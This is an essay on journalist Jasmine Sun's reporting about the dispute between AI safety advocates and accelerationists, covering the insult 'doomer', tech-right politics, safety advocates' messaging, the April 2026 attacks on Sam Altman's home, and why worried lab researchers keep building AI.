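# Jasmine Sun on the dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

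## Who Jasmine Sun is, how she works, and who the two camps are

Jasmine Sun is a San Francisco journalist who writes about what the people building artificial intelligence believe, how they talk and what they want from the technology. One of her recurring subjects is a dispute between two groups in and around the industry. AI safety advocates work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, above all human extinction or the loss of human control. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster, with little or no regulation. Both groups now lobby in Washington, so their dispute can affect American law as well as what the industry builds.

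Sun's view of the dispute is scattered across essays and interviews from 2025 and 2026. Many of them are ironic, and a reader often has to work out whether a sentence is her own opinion or her impression of someone else's.

### Career and writings

Sun says she earned a sociology degree at Stanford, cofounded Reboot and Kernel Magazine, a nonprofit publication by and for technologists, and worked on AI policy at Mozilla and elsewhere. She spent four years as a product manager at Substack, the newsletter platform, and left in 2025 to write independently. Dialectic's *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, the notes to a long podcast interview, says she took a large pay cut but had savings for a year and a job she could go back to. She became a contributing writer at The Atlantic in April 2026. *Jasmine Sun*, a short biography from Omidyar Network, one of her funders, also lists The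 New York Times and The Wall Street Journal among her outlets. She says she belongs to no camp.

Five texts carry most of her account:

- September 2025: *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a comic glossary of Silicon Valley slang in her newsletter. (An NPC is a background character in a video game.) Sun writes of August as already past, and the investor Hunter Walk called the essay her latest on 22 September, in *It might not be true, but it is real* (2025), so it very probably appeared in the first three weeks of that month.
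- February 2026: *my week with the AI populists*, a report on five days of meetings in Washington.
- 14 April 2026: *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), which she wrote after two attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. AI populism is her term for the view that AI is an elite political project that people should resist, however useful it is as a tool.
- 30 April 2026: a New York Times essay on the "permanent underclass", the people who would lose their economic leverage for good once AI did their work. It has circulated under two headlines, "The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night", as in *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026), and "Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass", as in *Frozen in Place*.
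- 4 June 2026: an hour-long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism, the movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. The recording date comes from its interviewer, Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, who posted a summary on 23 July.

These texts deserve different amounts of trust. Sun wrote the glossary "for fun", and her newsletter has no outside editor. Sun (2026) told her subscribers on 13 May, in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, that the Times essay took her two and a half months and more than 50 interviews. The 80,000 Hours interview is the least structured, but it is the best guide to her own opinions because Qureshi repeatedly asked for her view and Sun often said how common she thought a belief was.

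All five also came before the argument's audience changed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, credits that post with moving existential risk (the danger of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) to the center of public conversation. Sun's comments on the low standing of people who worry about existential risk describe the period before that post.

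### Why she studies beliefs

Sun calls her project an "anthropology of disruption", and she explained her reasons for it most fully to 80,000 Hours. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. So few people can do research at these frontier labs that the labs offer pay packages of $100 million to lure them away from one another. In a group that small, she argues, one person's idiosyncratic convictions can be "load bearing" for very large decisions about what the labs build, whom they sell it to and how it spreads. Anyone who wants to predict those decisions should find out what the people making them believe.

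She offered three cases. The engineers who wrote the internet's basic protocols, including Vint Cerf, thought networks in different countries and institutions should be able to communicate, so they chose open protocols, which the internet still runs on. DeepMind, which Sun calls arguably the first serious lab to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), had no product or business plan in its early days and was running out of money. Drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, Sun says Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund put in millions because he believed such a machine was possible, while his colleague Peter Thiel and other investors thought the bet was crazy. Her third case is Anthropic, which declines to sell to Chinese companies or the Chinese government and refused to let its Mythos model be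 used for mass surveillance, although the market would reward it for doing both. Sun traces these refusals to the beliefs of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In each case Sun mentions here, conviction prevailed over money, but three weeks earlier she had described a case where it did not. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she discussed Altman's stated wish to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and called the idea "basically cope". She wrote that employers decide how they use a product, and that the labs are under enormous financial pressure to build agents that work on their own. She did not expect Altman's intentions to change what OpenAI made.

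The two positions can be reconciled, but only by weakening the general claim. Sun qualified the Anthropic case by saying that a lab can keep to its principles if it alone has the best product. Cerf and Nosek acted before there was much of a market. Personal beliefs seem to matter most early on or when a company is well ahead, and less in a close race. Sun describes the current race between the labs as fierce, so her argument is weaker for the years she covers than for the history she draws on. It still gives a good reason to know what Amodei or Altman thinks.

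### How she works, and the limits of the method

She gathers her material by living among the people she writes about and going to their parties and conferences. For the project that led to the Times essay, she interviewed researchers at the frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, off the record for an hour each. She asked how they expected AI to affect the world, how hopeful they were, and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades. For longer pieces, according to Dialectic, she pitches editors a question she cannot yet answer and does about 25 interviews before she forms a strong opinion. She tells each source at the start that she is not looking for a quote. In Washington she spent five days going to coffees, happy hours and dinners from eight in the morning to ten at night.

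She also treats jokes as evidence. Humor, she writes in *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, "is a release valve for what you can't say". Her model is the way some observers read Chinese internet slang, such as *tangping* ("lying flat", or opting out of the career race). Most English-language headlines about China focus on its industrial strength, but these observers have learned from the slang about young city dwellers who feel crushed by the country's development.

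Qureshi objected that these might be "tech bros" striking a pose, and that Sun might be mistaking an aesthetic for a belief. Sun agreed that most people who joke about a permanent underclass do not literally believe in one. But she said she had talked to many young workers who took jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it, and a friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half of the friend's cohort was finishing early to join the labs. Career moves are the right kind of evidence to look for because they take more commitment than a joke. However, the Berkeley figure is one friend's estimate of one cohort, and lab salaries would draw people with or without the meme.

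Her evidence has other, more serious weaknesses. Many of her most striking quotations come from people she will not name, because they spoke off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets a listener repeat a remark but not identify the speaker, so nobody else can check them. She describes how common a belief is with phrases like "almost everyone I spoke to" and "the vast majority of people I know", without giving counts. Her figure of 50-odd interviews for the Times essay does not separate researchers from economists and policy experts.

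Walk admired Sun's slang essay but wondered in *It might not be true, but it is real* whether it fitted enough of the technology world or only a "narrow (but influential)" slice of very online San Franciscans between 18 and 32. Sun could answer that she wants to study an influential few. That answer works for her talks with lab researchers but less well for the glossary, which is largely about start-up founders and people who post on Twitter, few of whom will ever train a frontier model.

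In the summer of 2026, Sun spent ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan with people who were fighting data centers. She expected to hear about lost jobs and distrust of AI companies, but she mostly heard fury at local officials who had struck secret deals with developers. That August, she told the statistician and writer Nate Silver in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026) that the experience showed "what a bubble I was in".

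The safeguards Sun described to 80,000 Hours mostly concern whom she calls. She tries to reach every group with a stake in a story, including both political parties, academics, industry and policy people. When a company makes a claim about its technology, she asks independent experts about it. If people with no financial interest are also worried, as many are about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, she concludes that the worry is probably not marketing. Sometimes she gives a draft to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks whether each party she has quoted would consider its portrayal fair, which she distinguishes from flattering. These habits guard against slant, but they do less to make her sample representative. Checking how a draft portrays people cannot identify those she never met, and a fair portrayal does not show whether a tenth of researchers hold a belief or most of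 them do.

### The two camps in their own words

The safety advocates' best-known public statements date from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

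The fear behind both texts is that nobody knows how to give an AI system reliable goals. If engineers build one that is far more capable than people and its goals turn out to be wrong, people may be unable to stop it. Some advocates who share this fear want more technical research and mandatory testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to halt the race.

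The other camp, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its introduction to May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos presented it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement from which much of the safety community came. Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and his collaborators based their case on thermodynamics. They argued that life and civilization tend toward forms that capture and use ever more energy, that intelligence and markets are the means, and that holding them back would be harmful and eventually futile. The founders also said they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

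Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reached similar conclusions through a more familiar argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Techno-optimists, a wider group than e/acc, hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare. Andreessen argued that AI will save lives, and he called deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He listed the ideas of existential risk and tech ethics among his enemies and Beff Jezos among his patron saints.

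By the spring of 2026 both camps were also arguing about work. In the New Yorker podcast episode *Is Washington Up to the Challenge of A.I.?* (22 May 2026), Soares said that many of the people protesting against data centers can tell that companies are in a race that "will either kill them or make them a permanent underclass". David George of a16z had already published a rebuttal of the underclass idea, which Sun summarizes in her notes of 13 May. George relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of something in total once it becomes cheaper. Cheaper software has so far meant more demand for software and for the people who make it. George thinks those who predict mass unemployment wrongly assume that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

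## Her account of the accelerationists and of the insult "doomer"

David George answered the pessimists with economics, but Sun pays more attention to the names accelerationists call them. In her slang glossary, *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, she ends the entry on "decel" and "doomer" by claiming that in Silicon Valley a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be".

### From online joke to lobbying term

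"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", and Sun calls it a beautiful turn of phrase by the e/acc movement. It sounds like "incel", the name for men in an online subculture who blame women for their lack of sex, so it transfers contempt for incels to a person who wants, say, mandatory testing of AI models. Sun's deliberately absurd definition covers anybody who favors more than zero regulation of technology, or who would not raze a neighborhood to make room for a chip factory. She lists "low-T" (low testosterone) as a related term, so the insult suggests that the person is unmanly as well as wrong.

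People in Washington were already using the word "doomer" when Sun wrote. Lobbyists for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, were using the phrase "doomer science fiction" against supporters of export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

The Nvidia example shows how loosely people had come to use "doomer". A person can support export controls out of fear of the Chinese military and have no view on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, gains if lawmakers confuse the two concerns. McQue's (2026) NPR guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides, and "doomer" can cover several of them at once.

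In *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), a February episode of the Atlantic podcast Galaxy Brain, Sun explained where she thinks the hostility came from. In her account, people who feared AI had gained money and influence by working at AI companies, and many of Joe Biden's AI staff came from their circle or near it. Venture capitalists could not see why these people wanted to regulate such an incredible technology, and e/acc grew out of that reaction. The dates support only part of this account. E/acc dates from May 2022, before ChatGPT existed and more than a year before Biden signed an executive order on AI. Resentment of regulation probably explains why investors took up the movement, but it is a weaker explanation of why the movement began.

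### Three beliefs, and why they put the doomer last

Silicon Valley has many warring tribes, Sun writes in the glossary, but they share three beliefs:

1. Technology drives history. Economic growth, social liberalism and geopolitical power all come from it, and a society that falls behind in science will decline.
2. Brilliant, unusual individuals are the key to success, so neither bureaucrats nor collectives should control them.
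3. Markets are the most effective system ever created for producing inventions, finding out what is true and sorting talent. They let the best rise to the top.

She gets from these beliefs to the doomer's low status in a few lines, leaving most of the steps to the reader. If technology is the source of progress, slowing it harms everyone, so anyone who asks for a slowdown is a threat, even if they mean well. If gifted individuals must be free, asking officials to restrain them means siding with the mediocre. The doomer's doubt that people can control what they build also suggests a personal failing, because Silicon Valley prizes "agency", the confidence that one can get past any obstacle. And if markets reward the best, someone who petitions the government instead of founding a company looks like the loser of a fair contest.

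Sun is voicing the insiders' judgment here, not her own, but she leaves out the attribution when she writes that doomers stage hunger strikes outside AI labs but are too soft to last two weeks. She does the same in her entry on "NPCs", which says that an NPC always votes Democrat without knowing why and has no idea that AGI is coming. Read literally, that entry would mean that she despises most of her readers. When 80,000 Hours asked her about the doomer line in June 2026, she attributed the contempt to "the more accelerationist types". She said they think doomers would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and would "still be on the farms being peasants". She also said that she thinks many of the risks of AI are very serious.

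The remark about farms rests on a premise missing from the three beliefs, that AI will follow the pattern of earlier inventions. A person can accept all three beliefs and still fear AI, on the grounds that a machine more capable than its makers is unlike a loom or a steam engine. Contempt for doomers makes sense only to someone who assumes the missing premise, which the safety advocates deny. Sun seems to have noticed that the glossary was too sweeping. In June she counted effective altruists among Silicon Valley's tribes and said that "a lot of" the tribes, no longer all of them, firmly believe in progress.

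### Where the stigma is weaker

Qureshi asked how "doomer" could be such an insult when the heads of AI companies openly say that catastrophe is possible. Sun replied that she had mainly meant venture capital and startups, which she considers the majority of the tech industry. The word is less of an insult at the frontier labs, where many people share the fears. Some of the researchers behind the biggest breakthroughs, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are also among the most vocal about the dangers, and she thinks this gives technical safety work a lot of status among researchers. Safety work also helps the labs commercially, because a model that does not behave as intended is hard to sell. A safety researcher may "get made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen", but has money, colleagues and respect to make up for it.

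This is a big concession. Sun studies beliefs because she thinks a few people at the labs can steer the technology, and she finds the insult weakest among those people. Investors and founders can still influence AI through money and politics, so their contempt could do harm, but only indirectly.

### Who the accelerationists are and what they want

Sun takes the accelerationists' hopes seriously. She describes them as believing that only technology has ever brought growth, prosperity and equality, and that stopping it over a marginal chance of harm would throw away a future utopia. Many lab researchers share this hope, though perhaps not the confidence. It is less clear how many ordinary tech workers share it. In the glossary, Sun reports hearing "gentle singularity" and "personal superintelligence", two executives' terms for a happy outcome, more often as punch lines than as sincere predictions.

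In explaining the industry's politics, she gives more weight to its leaders' dislike of being controlled. On Galaxy Brain she described Silicon Valley's leaders as libertarians of a kind, who are comfortable with social liberalism and mostly willing to pay income tax but hate being told how to run their companies. Under Biden, the Federal Trade Commission pursued antitrust cases against big tech companies, regulators went after cryptocurrency firms, and the White House issued its order on AI. Employees had also become a political force inside the companies. In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, Sun recalled the industry's progressive lean in the late 2010s, when Google's staff protested the company's work on censored search for China. Executives like Andreessen came to feel that the Democrats had abandoned them.

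Her main source for this history is Andreessen's interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, which she considers largely honest. But it is one investor's account of his own motives, and he has reason to present his change of party as a matter of principle. Sun thinks other chief executives supported Trump because he rewards people who are nice to him.

The same history explains why accelerationists treat AI safety as a branch of "woke" politics. Sun said on the podcast that they see both doomers and social justice activists as restricting technology because of nebulous effects on society. She told 80,000 Hours that the insult comes mostly from the tech right, her term for technologists and investors allied with the American right. Andreessen and Sacks use it most loosely, and they are encouraging conservatives to think that anyone interested in AI safety also wants Facebook to censor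 them. Her own reporting suggests that safety advocates and social justice activists have different priorities. When she used to tell safety advocates that she worried about job losses, a standard concern of the left, they would roll their eyes because unemployment is less serious than extinction.

Sun's interviews with members of the tech right also show how fragile their alliance with Trump was. In posts on 6 June 2025, she introduced "Fit to rule", her conversation with an anonymous startup founder who had backed Trump in 2024 and now regretted it. She wanted to understand the tech right and "complicate" the usual picture of it. The founder told her that the talk of burning things to the ground had excited him until he began to realize what it meant.

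One founder is weak evidence, but by February 2026 Sun was describing a wider retreat from Trump. Tech leaders disliked his tariffs, his restrictions on visas for skilled workers and the government's purchase of a tenth of Intel. She thought many on the tech right felt a little embarrassed. They presented themselves more than ever as nonpartisan champions of progress and talked as little as possible about politics, but they did not become Democrats. If Sun is right, the wish to accelerate outlasted the enthusiasm for Trump, and the accelerationists and the tech right are overlapping groups rather than a single movement.

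### Vice signaling and its effects

Some young founders not only mock caution but advertise that they have none. Sun calls this vice signaling, which means winning attention and status by showing disregard for ordinary scruples. She gave 80,000 Hours two startups as examples. Mechanize promises to automate all human labor, and Cluely, which makes an AI assistant, adopted the slogan "Cheat on everything".

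On Galaxy Brain she traced much of the style to what she calls the Donald Trump school of marketing. Several founders told her they admired Trump less for his policies than for the way he operates. He took over a party, commanded loyalty and had a "delusional self-confidence" that they recognized in themselves. They concluded that attention is everything and that an outrageous slogan is an easy way to get it. Among people who think "doomer" is the worst thing to be, such a slogan also shows that its author is not one. But Sun's two examples are marketing, and they don't show how the companies behave or how many others have copied them.

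Sun claims that this culture has two practical effects. First, she argues, it makes caution look low-status, which keeps "very impressionable young people" out of safety work they would otherwise choose. Fashion plausibly does influence graduates. In March 2025 she reported that defense technology had become cool at Stanford, five years after students there held heated protests against working for the military. But she gave 80,000 Hours no figures on safety careers and no example of anyone the stigma had put off. The Berkeley doctoral students she mentioned were leaving early to join AI labs, which is a different choice from avoiding safety work.

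Her claim is also in some tension with what she said a few minutes later about the support available for technical safety research. The people she worries about most are journalists, academics and policy advocates outside the labs, who have less money and fewer allies. Much of the mockery they face comes from their own professions. Sun said that journalists make fun of colleagues who believe in existential risk, and that senior media people dismiss reporters on Tarbell fellowships, which fund AI journalism, as shills for Anthropic or for some crazy billionaire. That suspicion comes from distrust of the industry Andreessen defends, rather than from Andreessen himself.

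The second effect is on policy. Sun calls "doomer" an "extremely effective insult" in Washington because it lets Republicans dismiss a safety proposal as left-wing regulation. Nvidia's and Sacks's use of the word confirms that it reached people with power, but she did not name a bill that failed or a vote that changed because of it. In the same interview, she said the mood in Washington had shifted between her visits in early February and late March 2026. People who had doubted that policymakers took AI seriously began to say that voters' fears were forcing policymakers to do so. Congressional staff told her that their bosses wanted to act but did not yet know how. If these accounts are right, the insult was already losing force in Congress when she described it as effective.

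### How accelerationists defend the word

Accelerationists can reply that "doomer" describes a real error. In August 2025, Sacks argued that the doomers had wrongly predicted that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he said, several companies' models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another. Six months later, Sun made a similar point on Galaxy Brain without using the insult. She said Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined a single threshold after which a superintelligence takes over almost at once, but AI was improving in fits and starts and spreading through society slowly.

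The insult can also be defended on moral grounds. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI causes deaths. Anyone who believes that will think a rude name is a mild response to people who campaign for delay.

Both replies contain real arguments, which Sun's focus on status can obscure. However, Sacks's evidence concerns the models of mid-2025, and the warnings were always about more capable ones. The moral reply assumes that AI will not cause the catastrophe, which is the point in dispute. Neither reply justifies calling someone a "doomer" who supports export controls but has made no prediction about superintelligence.

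### The status claim after September 2026

In February 2026 Sun agreed that "classic doomerism" was on the wane, but that was out of date by September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI, published a resignation post on 8 September and said that neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, quotes his charge that they were "gambling with our lives" and points out that others had given such warnings before. Coxon's post spread far more widely than those earlier warnings. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, the technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) recounts hearing from people who rarely discuss AI and now wanted to know whether it would kill them.

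The reaction inside the labs supports her June qualification. Merchant links to posts by safety researchers still employed at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was one of those who spoke up. The newsletter Interconnects identifies him as the source of a widely repeated estimate that the risk of extinction exceeds 10%. People do not usually volunteer such a figure under their own names if it would disgrace them at work.

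But the attention Coxon's post received is not evidence of respect. Interconnects explains the post's reach by saying that "fear sells", which would be true whatever people thought of Coxon. The Information headlined its report *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Some of the scorn came from critics of the industry. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, treats "AI doomerism" as part of a billionaires' campaign to profit from panic, and repeats a report that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks. Merchant also rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks it may help the movement against big tech. Neither these responses nor the post's view count shows whether venture capitalists and founders, the group Sun was mainly describing, now think better of doomers.

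## Her account of the safety advocates and of worried researchers who build AI anyway

Sun criticizes the safety advocates, mostly for how they deal with other people, but she does not share the contempt behind the word "doomer".

### An exact and insular community

In *my week with the AI populists*, Sun writes that most effective altruists prefer "technocratic precision" to fiery slogans. She respects the trait but thinks it "does not always serve their goals". Her example is Andy Masley, whom she describes as the head of effective altruism in Washington. Opponents of AI had been claiming that ChatGPT uses ruinous amounts of water. Masley worries about AI himself and could have let a useful falsehood spread, but he wrote what Sun considers the best rebuttal of it because, in her view, he cares about AI risk but even more about rigorous reasoning. She agrees with him about the water and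 told 80,000 Hours that legislating on it would be a "total misallocation" of lawmakers' energy.

Masley's honesty gave the industry an argument, but it also gave people outside his movement a reason to trust him. Sun does not count this trust as a benefit of his honesty.

She found that possible allies in Washington kept their distance for other reasons. One conservative asked her whether the doomers really cared about children or were pretending to because talk of extinction had not worked. "Probably some of both", she replied. Another was open to a coalition but said a social conservative "isn't sending their kid to a playdate at the polycule" (a group of people linked by polyamorous relationships). Sun retold this in June 2026 in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, published as *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. In that version the speaker rules out the playdate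 first and then says he is willing to build coalitions, which sounds much warmer, so readers should not rely heavily on the exact words of her unnamed sources.

She also told Truex that she thinks the safety community is not at all exact about China. For years, she said, many of its members treated China as the bogeyman. Then, within about six months, some of the same people became open to an international pause and began to insist that Beijing feared rogue AI too, citing Chinese policy documents that were really about speech or labor. She suspects some of them are trying to "manufacture a consensus that may or may not actually exist". Sun named no one and admitted that she knows little about Chinese policy herself. If she is right, the rigor she admires in Masley is less reliable when a conclusion is convenient.

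### Jobs, honesty and audience

In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun accuses safety advocates of having worked almost exclusively on existential risk for years, at the expense of everyday concerns like jobs and mental health. When she raised job losses in early 2025, she got dismissive replies like "I don't worry much about short-term harms". She argues that even a well-behaved model can cause instability if companies release it into a society that is already angry and frightened, and that the advocates had paid little attention to this. She does not think their technical research was a mistake.

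Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator whose essays Sun recommends in the same post, makes the best case for the narrow focus. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. Data center bans and child safety laws can attract popular support, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. The article also explains that advocates originally avoided publicity because they feared it would set off a race to build dangerous AI. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

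Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies in the same article that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organized groups that take part will decide what the laws cover. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so advocates who campaign only on that risk may be ignored. Leicht gives a good reason not to build a mass movement around jobs, but advocates could have studied the effects on employment, or at least listened to a reporter who wanted to study them, without risking their credibility.

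Sun also criticizes the candor of effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community devoted to clear reasoning), who prize honesty even when it hurts them socially. She says she respects this but not the "total disregard for audience" that comes with it. She writes that "there are multiple ways to say a true thing" and cites as evidence a viral video by Senator Bernie Sanders that consists largely of AI executives describing AI's dangers in their own words.

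Sun also gave 80,000 Hours a less flattering explanation of why some company heads sound worried. Labs needed researchers who cared about safety, so even an executive who did not care had reason to sound worried. Such an executive focused on recruits and forgot that the public could hear too. This is a different failing from excessive honesty, and it does not apply to advocates who have no lab to staff.

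Blunt warnings have also persuaded people. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who by his own account knew nothing about AI, read a 2023 Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. According to Transformer, Sherman now runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to ordinary people.

Sun's own reasoning also supports candor. She told Truex that she believes Dario Amodei's warnings about job losses were sincere, partly because they made nobody like Anthropic more. She added that both Amodei and Sam Altman softened their language as their companies prepared to go public. If listeners trust a warning because it goes against the speaker's interests, a more palatable version will persuade them less. Sun asks only for better phrasing, but careful phrasing could strengthen many people's existing suspicion that talk of AI risk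 is marketing.

### The April 2026 attacks

Sherman's later career shows the danger of going too far the other way. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. Sun gives no examples of the "more inflammatory rhetoric" she objects to, but Sherman's remark would fit that description.

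She made the objection after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home at about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

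Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over a gunshot near the house. Sun treats this as a second attack on Altman, but Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) says it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with him. Police released the pair while the investigation continued.

Sun wrote that she did not know exactly what had motivated anyone, but she reported that the Molotov suspect had joined a PauseAI forum and published a post on existential risk that called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths". PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and its forum is a public server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never held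 a role or attended an event. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes a message he posted in December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", after which a moderator told him that calls for violence would get him banned.

NonZero Newsletter collects examples of others who went much further than Sun in blaming the safety movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism, saw a "long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said of the doomers' ideas that "they do have consequences". Sun writes that the violence is not the fault of safety writing or critical journalism, but that it "should be an expected consequence", especially of the angrier writing. These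 claims are compatible, because a person who warns millions of people that a few executives may get them all killed can expect that one of those millions might turn violent, and may still be right to give the warning.

In her own explanation of the violence, Sun also puts more weight on young people's hatred of elites, which she compares with the sympathy many of them felt for the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. Another case she describes supports this explanation. In Indiana that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS" and did not mention extinction.

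Safety advocates gave several replies. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls it a "ridiculous double standard" to blame people who raise awareness of a risk for what someone else does. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that violence and threats have grown against politicians of both parties, and says this growth requires "a non-AI explanation". He adds that the people on Instagram who were cheering had nothing to do with the safety movement.

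PauseAI also argues that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because without one, desperate people act alone with nobody to restrain them. Transformer supports this with the example of climate activism, where decades of dire warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. The comparison is imperfect, since climate campaigners seldom say that a handful of companies could kill everyone within a few years. The San Francisco case also fits PauseAI's argument poorly, because the suspect had found a peaceful movement and its moderators had urged restraint on him. But the case of one man who, according to his lawyer, was psychotic is weak evidence for either side about the effect of rhetoric.

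### Suspicion of effective altruists

Sun defends the advocates against a prejudice she sees in her own profession and in policy circles, where a link to effective altruism can damage a person's reputation. She told 80,000 Hours that Politico had run stories that tried to "witch hunt" anyone in AI policy with ties to effective altruist fellowships, so that others could discredit them. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the Washington left "think EAs are the devil".

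Sun asks who pays for policy advice, which is a fair question, and she thinks that anyone who does journalism or policy advocacy on a lab's payroll is "correctly seen as a shill". But she objects to treating a fellowship, or a belief in existential risk, as equally damning. The distinction is sensible but may become harder to apply. She reports in her Times essay, which also circulates as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), that Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars in personal donations to nonprofits, many of which work on preventing AI catastrophes. An organization that depends on those donations is legally independent of Anthropic but perhaps less so in practice.

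The stigma adds to her worry about independent journalists and policy researchers, who have less support than technical safety researchers. Many of the writers and policy advocates in her circle have left for the labs. But she said in the 80,000 Hours interview that philanthropists could not find enough organizations to fund with the money they wanted to spend on AI. So the shortage may be more of people willing to turn down a lab's salary than of money.

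### Why worried researchers build it

Many people at the labs fit neither camp. They expect AI to do serious harm, as the safety advocates do, and they are building it as fast as they can. When Sun asked researchers her question about the 17-year-old, almost none of them, whether libertarian, leftist or apolitical, knew what to advise. They told her that it was a scary time and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left. Sun says it is also "not an uncommon belief" at the labs that AI has roughly a 10% chance of killing everyone. She told 80,000 Hours that she probably wouldn't do her own work if she believed such things about it, so she asked the researchers why they did theirs.

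The most common answer was hope. If the labs get AI right, they said, it will cure every disease and perhaps end death, goods will cost almost nothing, and people will live on a basic income and spend their time with family and friends instead of doing demeaning work. Sun thinks this vision sincerely inspires them and makes a hard transition seem worthwhile. Their hope is conditional, so they can believe that AI will increase inequality by default and still work toward a future in which someone has prevented that. Their answer therefore need not conflict with what Sun told Truex that same month, that most people she speaks to expect AI to concentrate wealth and do not foresee abundance for everyone.

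Another answer, techno-determinism, disturbed Sun more. This is the belief that the path of technology is fixed and somebody will build AGI whatever anyone chooses. Sun summarizes the thought as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it". A worried employee at Anthropic reasons that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic left the race, so it is better to stay and make the product a little safer.

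The reasoning may be sound for each employee and still produce a result that none of them wants. One engineer's resignation changes very little, but employees at the other labs can make the same argument about Anthropic, and the race looks unstoppable partly because they all accept it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether AI creates an underclass is "basically a societal choice", a view inconsistent with strict determinism. But when she asked whether his new institute would lobby for the redistribution he had in mind, he said that would come at the end of "a very, very long chain of work".

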